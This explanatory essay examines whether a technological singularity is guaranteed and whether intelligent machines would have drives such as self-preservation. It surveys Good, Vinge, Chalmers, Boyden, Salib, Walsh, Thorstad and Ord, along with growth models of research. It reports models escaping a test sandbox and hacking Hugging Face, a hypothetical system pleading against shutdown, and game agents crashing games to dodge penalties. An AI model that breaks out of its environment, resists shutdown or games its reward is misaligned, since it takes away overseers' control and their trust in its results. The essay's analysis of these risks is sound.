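# Whether a technological singularity is guaranteed, and whether intelligent machines would have human drives

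## What the singularity is and what counts as a drive

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence grows so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Most accounts begin with a feedback loop in which people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine designs a better one, and the process repeats. This idea raises the questions of whether the loop, once started, must lead to runaway growth, and whether the resulting machines would have humanlike motives such as ambition, curiosity and a will to survive. These questions are separate, because a machine could in principle become enormously intelligent without having any ambition, and a fairly unintelligent machine could resist being shut down.

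### Good, Vinge and the feedback loop

An intelligence explosion is a rapid escalation of machine intelligence that occurs when machines design better machines, which design better ones in turn. The British statistician I. J. Good argued that this would happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. His wording only implies that the design step repeats, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

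Good's "unquestionably" is a strong word, because even if a machine could design a better successor, the successor might be only slightly better, the work might take a long time, or the machine might not do it. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

The word "singularity" is older than Good's paper. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tied the word to superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reasoned that once minds greater than ours drive progress, it will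 speed up and include the creation of still greater minds on a still shorter time scale. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. If nobody could automate the design work that increasingly complex hardware requires, he wrote, hardware performance would level off, leaving people with some very powerful computers but no runaway improvement. His claim of inevitability was therefore conditional: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will."

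### Self-improvement, takeoff and two senses of "singularity"

Recursive self-improvement means AI contributing to the making of more capable AI, whether or not progress accelerates as a result. This is broader than the self-reference that gives the term its name in popular accounts, where a program rewrites its own code. Ord uses the phrase even for cases in which humans still do almost all of the work or the gains quickly fizzle out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a stronger, autonomous form, in which AI systems do much of the work of generating, testing and implementing successive improvements with limited human direction. The weak form already exists. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that the industry had not yet reached the strong form, as people still chose the research goals, checked the results and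 oversaw the computing infrastructure.

A speed-up in AI progress also does not prove that the loop is at work, since companies may simply be buying more chips and hiring more staff. The stricter notion of self-sustaining acceleration excludes such cases, because it requires AI progress to keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) roughly describe the explosion as advances that would otherwise take years happening in months or less. They judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold for this, though newer systems are probably getting close.

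In a fast takeoff, machine intelligence goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in a short time, such as days or months. Writers are often vague about the speed. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote only that human-level AI might lead "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole, while Vinge mentioned a story by Greg Bear in which the major changes take hours. The vagueness matters because a society would be in a very different position if it had ten years to respond rather than a weekend.

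In mathematics the word "singularity" has a narrower meaning: a quantity reaches infinity in finite time. Ord illustrates it with the equation

dA/dt = kAʳ

A is a measure of an AI system's capability, the left-hand side is the speed at which A grows, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly current capability feeds back into growth. If r = 1, A grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same time and A stays finite at every date. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A grows without limit as a particular date approaches. For example, if r = 2, k = 1 and A starts at 1, with time in years, the first doubling takes six months, the second three months and the third about six weeks, and infinitely many doublings fit into one year.

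Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real machine to follow such a curve to its end. Some practical or conceptual limit would stop it first. The curve may still be a good model of part of the machine's progress, and that part could cover a very large range of capabilities.

Public talk about the singularity is much looser. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity" in a podcast that ABC News covered in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's October 2026 meeting that the singularity had begun. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) explains that he means AI speeds up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up. The journalist Harsh Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, observes that the industry's leaders use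 the same vocabulary for several different positions; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for example, spoke only of "the foothills". Clark's claim could be true even if AI progress is merely exponential and people still direct the research, so it would be little evidence that Good's explosion is coming and no evidence of a vertical asymptote.

### Goals, and the motives people have

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. Money is an instrumental goal for someone saving to buy a house, and a final goal for a miser, who wants the money itself. The two may behave identically for years, but if a relative gives each of them a house, only the miser will keep saving.

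Both terms apply to machines if "goal" just describes what a system's behaviour reliably brings about and what the system does when something gets in the way. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a test had escaped their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. ABC News reported that, according to OpenAI, the models had identified the company as a possible source of material for completing the test. On that account the break-in was instrumental, and explaining it doesn't require supposing that the models valued breaking in for its own sake.

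Human ambition, curiosity and the survival instinct differ from goals of this sort in two ways. First, people feel them. Fear and pain make a person pull away from a fire before they reason about the value of staying alive, and an unanswered question can bother someone who has no use for the answer. Second, they carry over from one situation to another. An ambitious clerk who becomes a manager usually wants something more, and the fear that keeps a person back from a cliff edge also makes them careful in deep water or on a dark road.

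A drive is a standing disposition to seek something, such as survival, power or knowledge, across many situations. Self-preservation is behaviour that keeps a system running or unmodified. Neither term implies feeling or consciousness, and whether machines feel anything is a separate and much harder question. A single protest against a shutdown is at most an instance of self-preserving behaviour. To show that a machine has a drive, one would have to find the same tendency in many different tasks and settings.

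The philosopher Nick Bostrom named two theses about goals that frame much of the debate. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same instrumental goals useful, including self-preservation.

### Four ways to get a machine that objects to a shutdown

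Suppose a company uses an AI system to manage its warehouse stock. An engineer tells the system that she will switch it off tonight, and it replies with a request that she leave it running. At least four things could explain the reply.

The system may value its continued operation as an end in itself, because training or selection put that value there. This could happen if the company had run hundreds of variants over the years and made new versions by copying whichever ones were still running. Variants that talked engineers out of a shutdown would have left more copies, and after enough rounds the tendency could be widespread, even if it served no other purpose. Such a system would object to being shut down even if the warehouse were empty and the company had closed. This kind of drive is the closest parallel to an animal's survival instinct.

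Staying on may instead be useful for another goal. The system's task is to keep the shelves full, which it can't do while it is off. A goal and some ability to foresee consequences are enough to produce this behaviour, without anyone building in a survival drive. The system should then stop objecting if the engineer shows that a replacement will do the job at least as well. But since a shutdown interferes with nearly any unfinished task, this behaviour could appear in so many settings that an observer would mistake it for an instinct.

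Imitation is a third possibility. If the system is a language model, it has learned from a vast amount of human writing, including stories in which a computer pleads for its life. The engineer's message resembles the opening of such a scene, and the model continues it. In that case, the response ought to depend heavily on the wording. The model might plead after a dramatic farewell but simply acknowledge a dry maintenance notice. It might also plead eloquently and then do nothing to prevent the shutdown.

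The designers may also have built the behaviour in on purpose. If unplanned stoppages cost the company money, its programmers might make the system ask for confirmation before anyone turns it off. Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots a similar rule: a robot must protect its own existence as long as this harms no human and disobeys no order. A deliberate rule may not work as intended, but someone can look it up and rewrite it.

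The engineer sees the same message in all four cases. To find out which explanation is right, she would have to change the circumstances, for instance by finishing the task, offering a successor or rewording the announcement, and see whether the system still objects. More than one explanation can also apply to the same system. It might start pleading out of imitation, and if that happened to keep it running long enough to receive rewards in training, the training could then make the pleading more persistent.

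### How a language model is made

Most of today's evidence about drive-like behaviour comes from large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. In pretraining, a model learns to predict very large amounts of mostly human-written text. It assigns probabilities to what comes next in a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. The pretrained model can continue a recipe, a quarrel or a villain's monologue, and has no settled role. Post-training turns it into an assistant or agent. Developers train it on examples of good answers, or towards the answers that people or other models prefer when comparing pairs. They also use reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a numerical reward. Chan and colleagues describe how, in mathematics and programming, models produce their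 own attempts and learn from whether those attempts succeed.

Each training stage suggests a different possible explanation for the warehouse system's reply. The system may be imitating text from pretraining, or developers could have instilled the trait deliberately through the examples and comparisons used in post-training. The traits that reinforcement learning produces are the least predictable, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, including habits nobody intended. If staying in operation or gathering information helped across many training tasks, a model might learn to do these things even when they no longer serve any task. Experiments can test whether this happens in practice.

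### Where the two questions meet

The neuroscientist Ed Boyden argued in a 2009 essay that intelligence without motivation might achieve very little. If he is right, a runaway process of machines designing machines needs a motive to start it and keep it going. The machines' owners could supply that motive, so a system with no ambition of its own could still take part in an intelligence explosion. Vinge based his case for inevitability on human rivalry. He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that a law against them only ensures that someone else gets them first. The leading AI companies are already trying to automate their own research, as Chan and colleagues note.

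The danger of the process depends heavily on what goals the resulting systems pursue. Good partly recognised this when he called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge complained that Good had not followed the thought through. Self-improvement makes the wrong goals more dangerous because goals can pass from one generation of systems to the next, and Ord warns that a single AI with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that if systems can fully build their own successors, the methods for securing them, monitoring them and shaping their behaviour become much more important.

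Vinge took some comfort in machines having a different origin from ours. He wrote that millions of years of evolution have taught humans to regard competition "in a deadly light", and that a creature built from nothing might be far more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". Language models fit this hope only in part, because although they have no ancestors that fought for food, their makers trained them on the writings of humans, who do have such ancestors.

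## Arguments that an intelligence explosion depends on conditions, motivation among them

In his famous 1965 passage, Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines, without mentioning that such a machine might never do so or that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. He had considered both possibilities three years earlier. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one. He thought people could get round this by letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also bet that machine intelligence had no ceiling.

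In an earlier version of the argument, the machine's wishes hardly matter. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, imagined people putting a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, so the motive came from the people. In the 1962 essay, he used "explosive" to mean only that progress would be far faster than any science had seen before, which is a weaker claim than a modern reader may assume.

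The form of Good's argument does not guarantee its conclusion, as a parody in *The Singularity: A Reply* shows. The philosopher David Chalmers, who takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, heard the parody from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In it, a superteacher is someone we train to surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a teaching explosion would unquestionably follow. Chalmers suggests that this reasoning fails because we may not know how to train a superteacher, a teacher who is 10 per cent better need not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and human brains have limited capacity. Designing machines may differ from teaching on all these points, but anyone relying on Good's argument has to show that it does.

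### The argument premise by premise

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument so that a critic would have to say which part was false. In his notation, AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

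1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, then absent defeaters AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, then absent defeaters AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument could succeed without a fast takeoff.

Chalmers bases his argument that there will be AI mainly on the brain. If the brain is a machine, and people learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, the simulation will be AI. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. In his later reply he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because human intelligence may have been an extraordinary fluke. Our existence doesn't rule that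 out, because only creatures that had evolved intelligence could ask how likely it was.

The step from AI to AI+ requires an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to make it reliably produce geniuses. Simulating a brain ever more closely would also stop increasing intelligence at some point. Chalmers thinks that programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are extendible, and that AI reached by some other route would probably help people find an extendible method.

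The explosion comes in the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers imagines a chain of systems, each designing a successor more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed margin. The chain depends on his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the margin is 10 per cent and superintelligence requires a hundred times human intelligence, the chain needs 49 generations, since 1.1⁴⁹ is just over 100. The thesis therefore has to hold for many generations, but not indefinitely.

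The thesis would fail if intelligence had a ceiling not far above ours, if people could not build anything more intelligent than themselves, or if each gain were smaller than the last. Chalmers notes that the argument applies to any ability that helps create more of itself, such as programming, so it does not require intelligence to be a single thing. But an explosion in such an ability could matter little by itself. People care about programming ability largely because of what else might increase with it, and Chalmers finds it more plausible that scientific ability would increase than that happiness would.

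Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A ceiling on intelligence isn't a defeater, because it would mean the systems lacked that capacity. His conclusion is therefore not just the trivial claim that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it.

He divides defeaters into two groups. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a war that sets technology back or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are a lack of will and active prevention. People might lose enthusiasm for building AI+ as it came closer, or governments might ban it. AI+ systems might be disinclined to create successors, because their designers made them so or because they worked out that successors would not serve their interests. They might also be able to stop anyone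 else from creating them.

Chalmers doubts that people could prevent an explosion indefinitely. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the United States government might try to prevent one, the consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power might then produce one first. One could argue that a single AI+ that greatly valued creating better AI would be enough to overcome any lack of motivation. Chalmers accepts that this may be right if such a system comes first, but if others precede it, they may control it and prevent an explosion. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, but he finds it far from obvious that there will be any.

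### A clever machine with nothing to do

*The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (Boyden, 2009), a short, speculative column for MIT Technology Review, had already considered what might motivate the machine itself. Boyden argues that intelligence alone changes nothing in the world. Something must also pursue a goal doggedly, sometimes ignoring how bad the odds are. Films tend to give superintelligent machines the goal of enslaving or exterminating humanity. Boyden finds it just as plausible that they would resemble Marvin, the robot in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that mostly uses its vast mind to sit around and complain. A very advanced machine might calculate that the sun will burn out in a few billion years, conclude that inventing a smarter machine is pointless, and play video games from then on.

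An intelligence explosion requires every machine in the sequence, not just the first, to be motivated to build a successor and to give it the same motivation. Boyden calls this "motivation amplification", and observes that people find it very hard to pass on their enthusiasm for a big idea to the next generation. Suppose a machine working at full effort can design a successor 10 per cent better than itself, but each generation puts in half as much effort as the one before. The gains are then 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, and never total more than about 21 per cent. Chalmers uses the same sequence to illustrate diminishing returns, so someone who saw only the machines' scores couldn't tell whether the design problems had become harder or the machines were putting in less effort.

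More intelligence also brings more options, but these do not necessarily lead to more effective action. Some options distract from the original goal, and a larger number takes longer to compare. An engineer with twenty independent yes-or-no design choices has about a million combinations to consider, and one with forty has about a trillion. Boyden argues that a mind can make many plans at once but has the resources to carry out only a few.

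A motive can also be diverted to a substitute that simulates the satisfaction it aimed at. Boyden's examples are drug addiction and compulsive checking of e-mail. Salib (2024) gives a machine example in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. Programs learning to play video games received a penalty whenever the game killed them, and some avoided it by finding complicated ways to crash the game just before they lost, without playing any better. A self-improving system with the same flaw might keep raising its test scores without making its successors more capable.

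Boyden concludes that the loop may end in a fixed point, a value that a rule leaves unchanged. Applying the rule repeatedly often brings nearby values closer to it. Suppose each machine's score is half its predecessor's plus 60. If the first machine scores 100, its successors score 110, 115 and 117.5. The scores settle at 120, because half of 120 plus 60 is 120. Starting higher doesn't change this, since a first machine that scored 200 would have successors scoring 160, 140 and 130. If each machine instead scores 1.1 times as much as its predecessor, the scores never stop growing.

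| Generation | Half the last score plus 60 | 1.1 times the last score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 121 |
| 3 | 117.5 | 133.1 |
| 10 | 119.98 | 259.4 |
| 25 | 120.00 | 1,083.5 |

Machines build better machines in both columns, but Chalmers's proportionality thesis fails in the middle column, where a 10 per cent improvement in the designer, from 100 to 110, leads to a successor that is only about 4.5 per cent better, at 115. Repeated improvement alone therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion, and the arithmetic doesn't show which rule real machines would follow. Boyden doesn't estimate this either. He worries about a social fixed point, a peaceful and very boring state in which people stay plugged into the Internet watching videos for ever. He wants designers to start working out rules for technologies that would motivate people towards some high goal,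 or at least away from such dead ends.

### Where the motive could come from

The obvious reply to the Marvin example is that his owner can supply the motive, as in Good's 1959 version and in AI companies' current attempts to automate their research. Good also argued that an unfeeling machine could have a motive, since a homing missile behaves as if it had one.

The reply shows that the process can continue even if the machine has no large goal of its own. But the owners' motives can also fail. Owners may run out of money, become frightened of what they are building, or face a ban, all of which fall under Chalmers's motivational defeaters. As machines take over more of the work, the process depends more on whether the goal the owners assigned survives each redesign. Engineers who test every new generation have a chance to correct a goal that has drifted, but if twenty generations went by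 over a weekend, they would discover any drift only after all twenty had been built.

Another reply, which doesn't rely on owners, is that being more intelligent helps with almost any goal, so almost any goal could give a machine a motive to improve itself. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this argument and concludes that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. The argument is strongest for machines with large, open-ended goals. A machine whose only goal is to proofread one letter would finish long before a redesign could help, and Marvin has no goal that extra intelligence would help with.

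Even a machine with a large goal might hold back from improving itself. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that the usual reasons for people to fear more capable AI also apply to an AI that could build one. (He uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.) Suppose a machine's goal is to maximise the number of paper clips it makes itself. If it copies that goal into a more capable successor, the successor will maximise its own output and compete with its maker for steel. The machine could rewrite its own code instead, but this might change its goals. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib adds that the altered machine would want to keep its new goals and would not change back.

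Salib therefore predicts a plateau near human level, at least if the machines get to decide. Recognising the danger seems to require only about human-level intelligence, but perhaps no human or machine yet knows how to make a more capable system keep the right goals. He concedes that some machines might become able to improve themselves before they could recognise the danger, and that others might solve the problem of goals first.

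Salib's prediction has weaknesses beyond the ones he concedes. Some improvements don't change a system's goals, such as running the same program on more or faster chips, which is close to the remedy Good proposed in 1962. People who see the danger in more capable AI also keep building it because they fear their rivals will overtake them, and machines could face the same pressure. Salib thinks machines could cooperate more easily than people do, and cites work in algorithmic game theory. A company could also have engineers or another machine build a better system, even if the existing one were unwilling to. Reluctant machines could stop an explosion only if they could resist their owners, which would itself be alarming.

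### Speed, thresholds and the skill of improving

Other objections concern whether machines would have the necessary capacity, rather than the motive. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence but doubted that runaway growth would follow.

One idea he disputes is that faster chips will bring greater intelligence. A dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess, and human intelligence depends on years of experience as well as on speed. This is a good objection to forecasts that extend the trend in computing power. It is weaker against Good's argument, because his loop begins with a machine that can already design machines. An engineer who thinks faster is a better comparison for that machine than a dog who does. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018)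 cites Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might think up to a million times faster than a human, which would fit a year of thought into about half a minute. But the engineer's experiments and factories would not speed up to match.

Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be the tipping point, since Copernicus and Darwin taught us that we are less special than we thought, and human intelligence covers a wide range. The best answer is that AI's current designers are human, so a machine has to match human designers before it can replace them. Chalmers adds that the loop could in principle start with a system well below human level, if it could improve itself. Walsh objects that such answers assume what they need to prove, which is that humans are intelligent enough to build a machine that can start the loop. In an extract from his later book *2062* that Scroll.in published, he suggests that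 the tipping point might lie well above human intelligence, which Good's reasoning doesn't exclude. In that case, we might never build a machine that reaches it.

Walsh distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to improve that skill, an objection he counts among his strongest. Deep Speech 2, a program by the Chinese company Baidu, learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people do, but this did not improve its learning algorithm. Walsh raises the objection against Chalmers's claim that if machine learning produces AI, people will probably be able to improve the learning algorithm soon afterwards. He asks why that should be likely when progress on such algorithms has been neither quick nor easy.

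One can reply that designing learning algorithms is also a task, which developers can train a system to do. Nobody expected a speech recogniser to redesign itself. Walsh's observation that only people had improved the algorithms is also out of date, because AI systems now contribute to AI research under human direction. He is still right that being good at one intellectual task doesn't guarantee being good at designing learning algorithms.

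Physical laws and the theory of computation set limits as well. No machine can send a signal faster than light, and some mathematical problems have no general method that any computer could use to solve them. These limits rule out infinite intelligence, but a very large finite increase would be enough for Chalmers's conclusion. He thinks evolution is unlikely to have brought human intelligence close to the maximum. Walsh agrees that there is no reason to believe it has, but he also sees no reason to assume that the maximum is far above us.

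He also raises a minor objection about measurement. Exponential growth looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so whether intelligence "explodes" depends on the scale used. Chalmers accepts this and restricts his argument to measures that roughly match our ordinary judgements of intelligence. If machines went from designing toys to designing cities within a year, the change would be worrying on any scale.

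The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had made similar arguments a year before Walsh and also considered the evidence on the other side. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) matched his earlier arguments to each of Walsh's six. He too thinks the singularity may not happen, but he leans towards expecting it to. Two experts can accept much the same list of obstacles and still disagree about the odds, because they can differ on how large each obstacle is.

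### Whether one improvement predicts the next

In Walsh's simplest numerical example, a system's gains halve each time. If it starts at 100 and first gains 50, it then gains 25, 12.5 and so on, and never gets past 200. Chalmers has to defend the proportionality thesis to rule out such an outcome. His main evidence is historical. Alan Turing's design ability seems relatively close to an average human's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing of importance.

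Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this example comes from a single moment very early in the history of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it is weak evidence about the fortieth round of self-improvement. Thorstad also argues that it confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than him but unable to design a computer. Chalmers could rephrase his argument in terms of design ability alone, but Thorstad doubts that Turing's machines had any, or that Turing's advantage over an average person was small.

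Replacing human researchers with machines may not speed up research as much as one would expect. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish are caught first. A better angler catches more, but the remaining fish are still the difficult ones. Bottlenecks are another problem. If a ten-week design cycle includes one week of manufacturing that can't be shortened, machines can make the cycle at most ten times faster, even if they reduce the other nine weeks to almost nothing. One can answer that a tenfold gain is still enormous, and that the machines could work on speeding up manufacturing next. But for acceleration to continue, they would have to clear every later bottleneck too.

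Thorstad also argues more generally that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and that rapid growth often levels off. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

The strength of evidence needed depends on the claim. Thorstad disputes the claim that machine intelligence will grow at a sustained, accelerating rate and quickly exceed ours by orders of magnitude. By his standard, even a doubling of intelligence every two years may be too slow, because a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Twenty years would still satisfy Chalmers's "within decades". Someone could therefore accept most of Thorstad's case against a sudden explosion and still expect superintelligence within a working lifetime.

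That slower outcome still depends on the proportionality thesis. In his reply to his commentators, Chalmers says that he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible, and that the prospects for a full-blown singularity may depend largely on this thesis and the structure of the space of possible minds. A single success, whether Turing's or a machine's, cannot show whether the thesis holds, because in the table above the rule that stalls at 120 and the rule that grows indefinitely both begin with a step from 100 to 110.

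## Growth models and measurements of AI speeding up AI research

To find out whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder, economists who study research write an equation for how fast progress happens at each level of technology, solve it, and then try to measure the numbers in it. For AI, the simplest version is Ord's growth equation:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A can stand for the capability of AI systems or for how efficiently they use computing power. Doubling A multiplies the rate of improvement by 2ʳ.

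Suppose k = 1 and A starts at 1. If r = 1/2, the solution is A = (1 + t/2)², which reaches 4 at time 2. If r = 1, the solution is A = eᵗ, which is about 7.4 at time 2. If r = 2, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity at time 1, so A has no value at time 2.

| Time | r = 1/2 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
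| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | none |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | none |

Halfway to the singularity, the three values of A are still close together, so someone with rough early data could hardly tell which curve they were on. When r is below 1, A never stops growing, although each doubling takes longer than the one before (about 1.4 times as long with r = 1/2). Ord points out that an equation of this form can't produce a ceiling without an extra term that becomes important as A gets large. Boyden's fixed point, where the scores settle at a particular value, is therefore a different kind of slowdown from the one economists usually model.

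### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

The exponent combines two effects that the economist Charles Jones built into a model of research in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ = 0.7, doubling the staff makes research only about 1.6 times as fast, because some newcomers repeat each other's work or wait for one another. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, a positive β makes the percentage growth of A fall as A rises. This matches experience in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where, as Chan and colleagues note, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more research labour.

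AI changes the model because the technology can supply its own researchers. The number of AI researchers a company can run is roughly its computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its systems, A. Replacing L with C × A gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

so if the company buys no more chips, r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates when λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers speed up discovery by more than the harder ideas slow it down. With λ = 0.7, a β of 0.5 gives r = 1.2 and acceleration, while a β of 0.9 gives r = 0.8 and a slowdown.

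Since A here measures efficiency, the equation describes a workforce that grows without its members becoming more intelligent. Ord calls this a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

Researchers mostly estimate the ratio λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Some also call this ratio r, and it passes 1 exactly when the exponent does, but the two are different numbers, so "return to research" is a clearer name for the ratio. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If the return stayed that high after machines had taken over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

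That forecast depends heavily on an uncertain number, for which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists central estimates from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Most of the ranges around these estimates include 1. The forecast also assumes full automation, which has not happened. Extra researchers would also need computing power for their experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion if research experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a very large model, but in some cases researchers extrapolate successfully from very small ones.

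### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

In the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. If A instead grows at the rate A × log A, it eventually overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date. Starting from 2.7, it reaches about 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two and more than 500 million after three. An exponential growing at the rate A from the same start reaches only about 55 after three.

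The two forms differ in how quickly the doublings speed up. With r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the times add up to a finite total. With A × log A, the doubling times eventually shrink roughly like 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a series with no finite sum. Such growth could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number, because researchers learn a little from one another's work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of the best-known proponents of the singularity, preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord thinks that duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily push growth out of this narrow range.

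His more important result concerns the time it takes to go round the feedback loop once, which he calls the generation time. In the equations so far, every tiny gain feeds back into research instantly. Real developers have to design a system, train it, and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Suppose each round takes one unit of time and adds A² to A, a step-by-step version of the r = 2 case. A then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is very fast, but A is finite after every round, and only a limited number of rounds can take place before any given date.

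For A to reach infinity, the generation time must approach zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Rounds lasting a year, six months, three months and so on would take two years in total, but rounds lasting a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on would go on forever. Even adding just 1 to A in every round is enough for a singularity if the rounds shorten fast enough, but if they don't, no gain per round is large enough.

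In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets the condition. If machine researchers kept doubling computing speed, each doubling would also make the researchers twice as fast and halve the wait for the next one. If the first doubling took two years, speed would become infinite after four. The limits of factories and physics would stop this long before then. The improvement loops in real AI development also vary enormously in length. An agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but designing a better pretraining process takes months, and replacing the technology that prints computer chips takes decades. Ord finds it highly unlikely that developers could bring these times arbitrarily close to zero. The fastest loops involve only a small part of what makes a system better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon unless the slower loops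 advance too. Large training runs can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, although developers can keep improving a trained model in the meantime.

Ord considers it plausible that growth would begin as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as machines shortened each round of improvement, settle into a faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, and then level off. This pattern would not make the process safe. Even if machines only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

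His analysis also implies that, without strong assumptions about the equation, no finite run of data can confirm or rule out a singularity, because whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its whole future course. For example, if monthly growth rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and the pattern continued, A would still be finite at every date. The choice of measure is also a problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. This number could go to infinity simply because a model had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the test, though it might still be poor at learning new things.

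### The strength of the feedback loop

Measuring the feedback directly avoids some of these difficulties. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adapts the reproduction number used for epidemics, where an infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. The version for AI research compares the extra research productivity from an improvement with the growing difficulty of further progress. On this view, progress starts to amplify itself when the number crosses a threshold, rather than when machines reach a particular level of intelligence. That partly answers Walsh's question about why human intelligence should be the tipping point.

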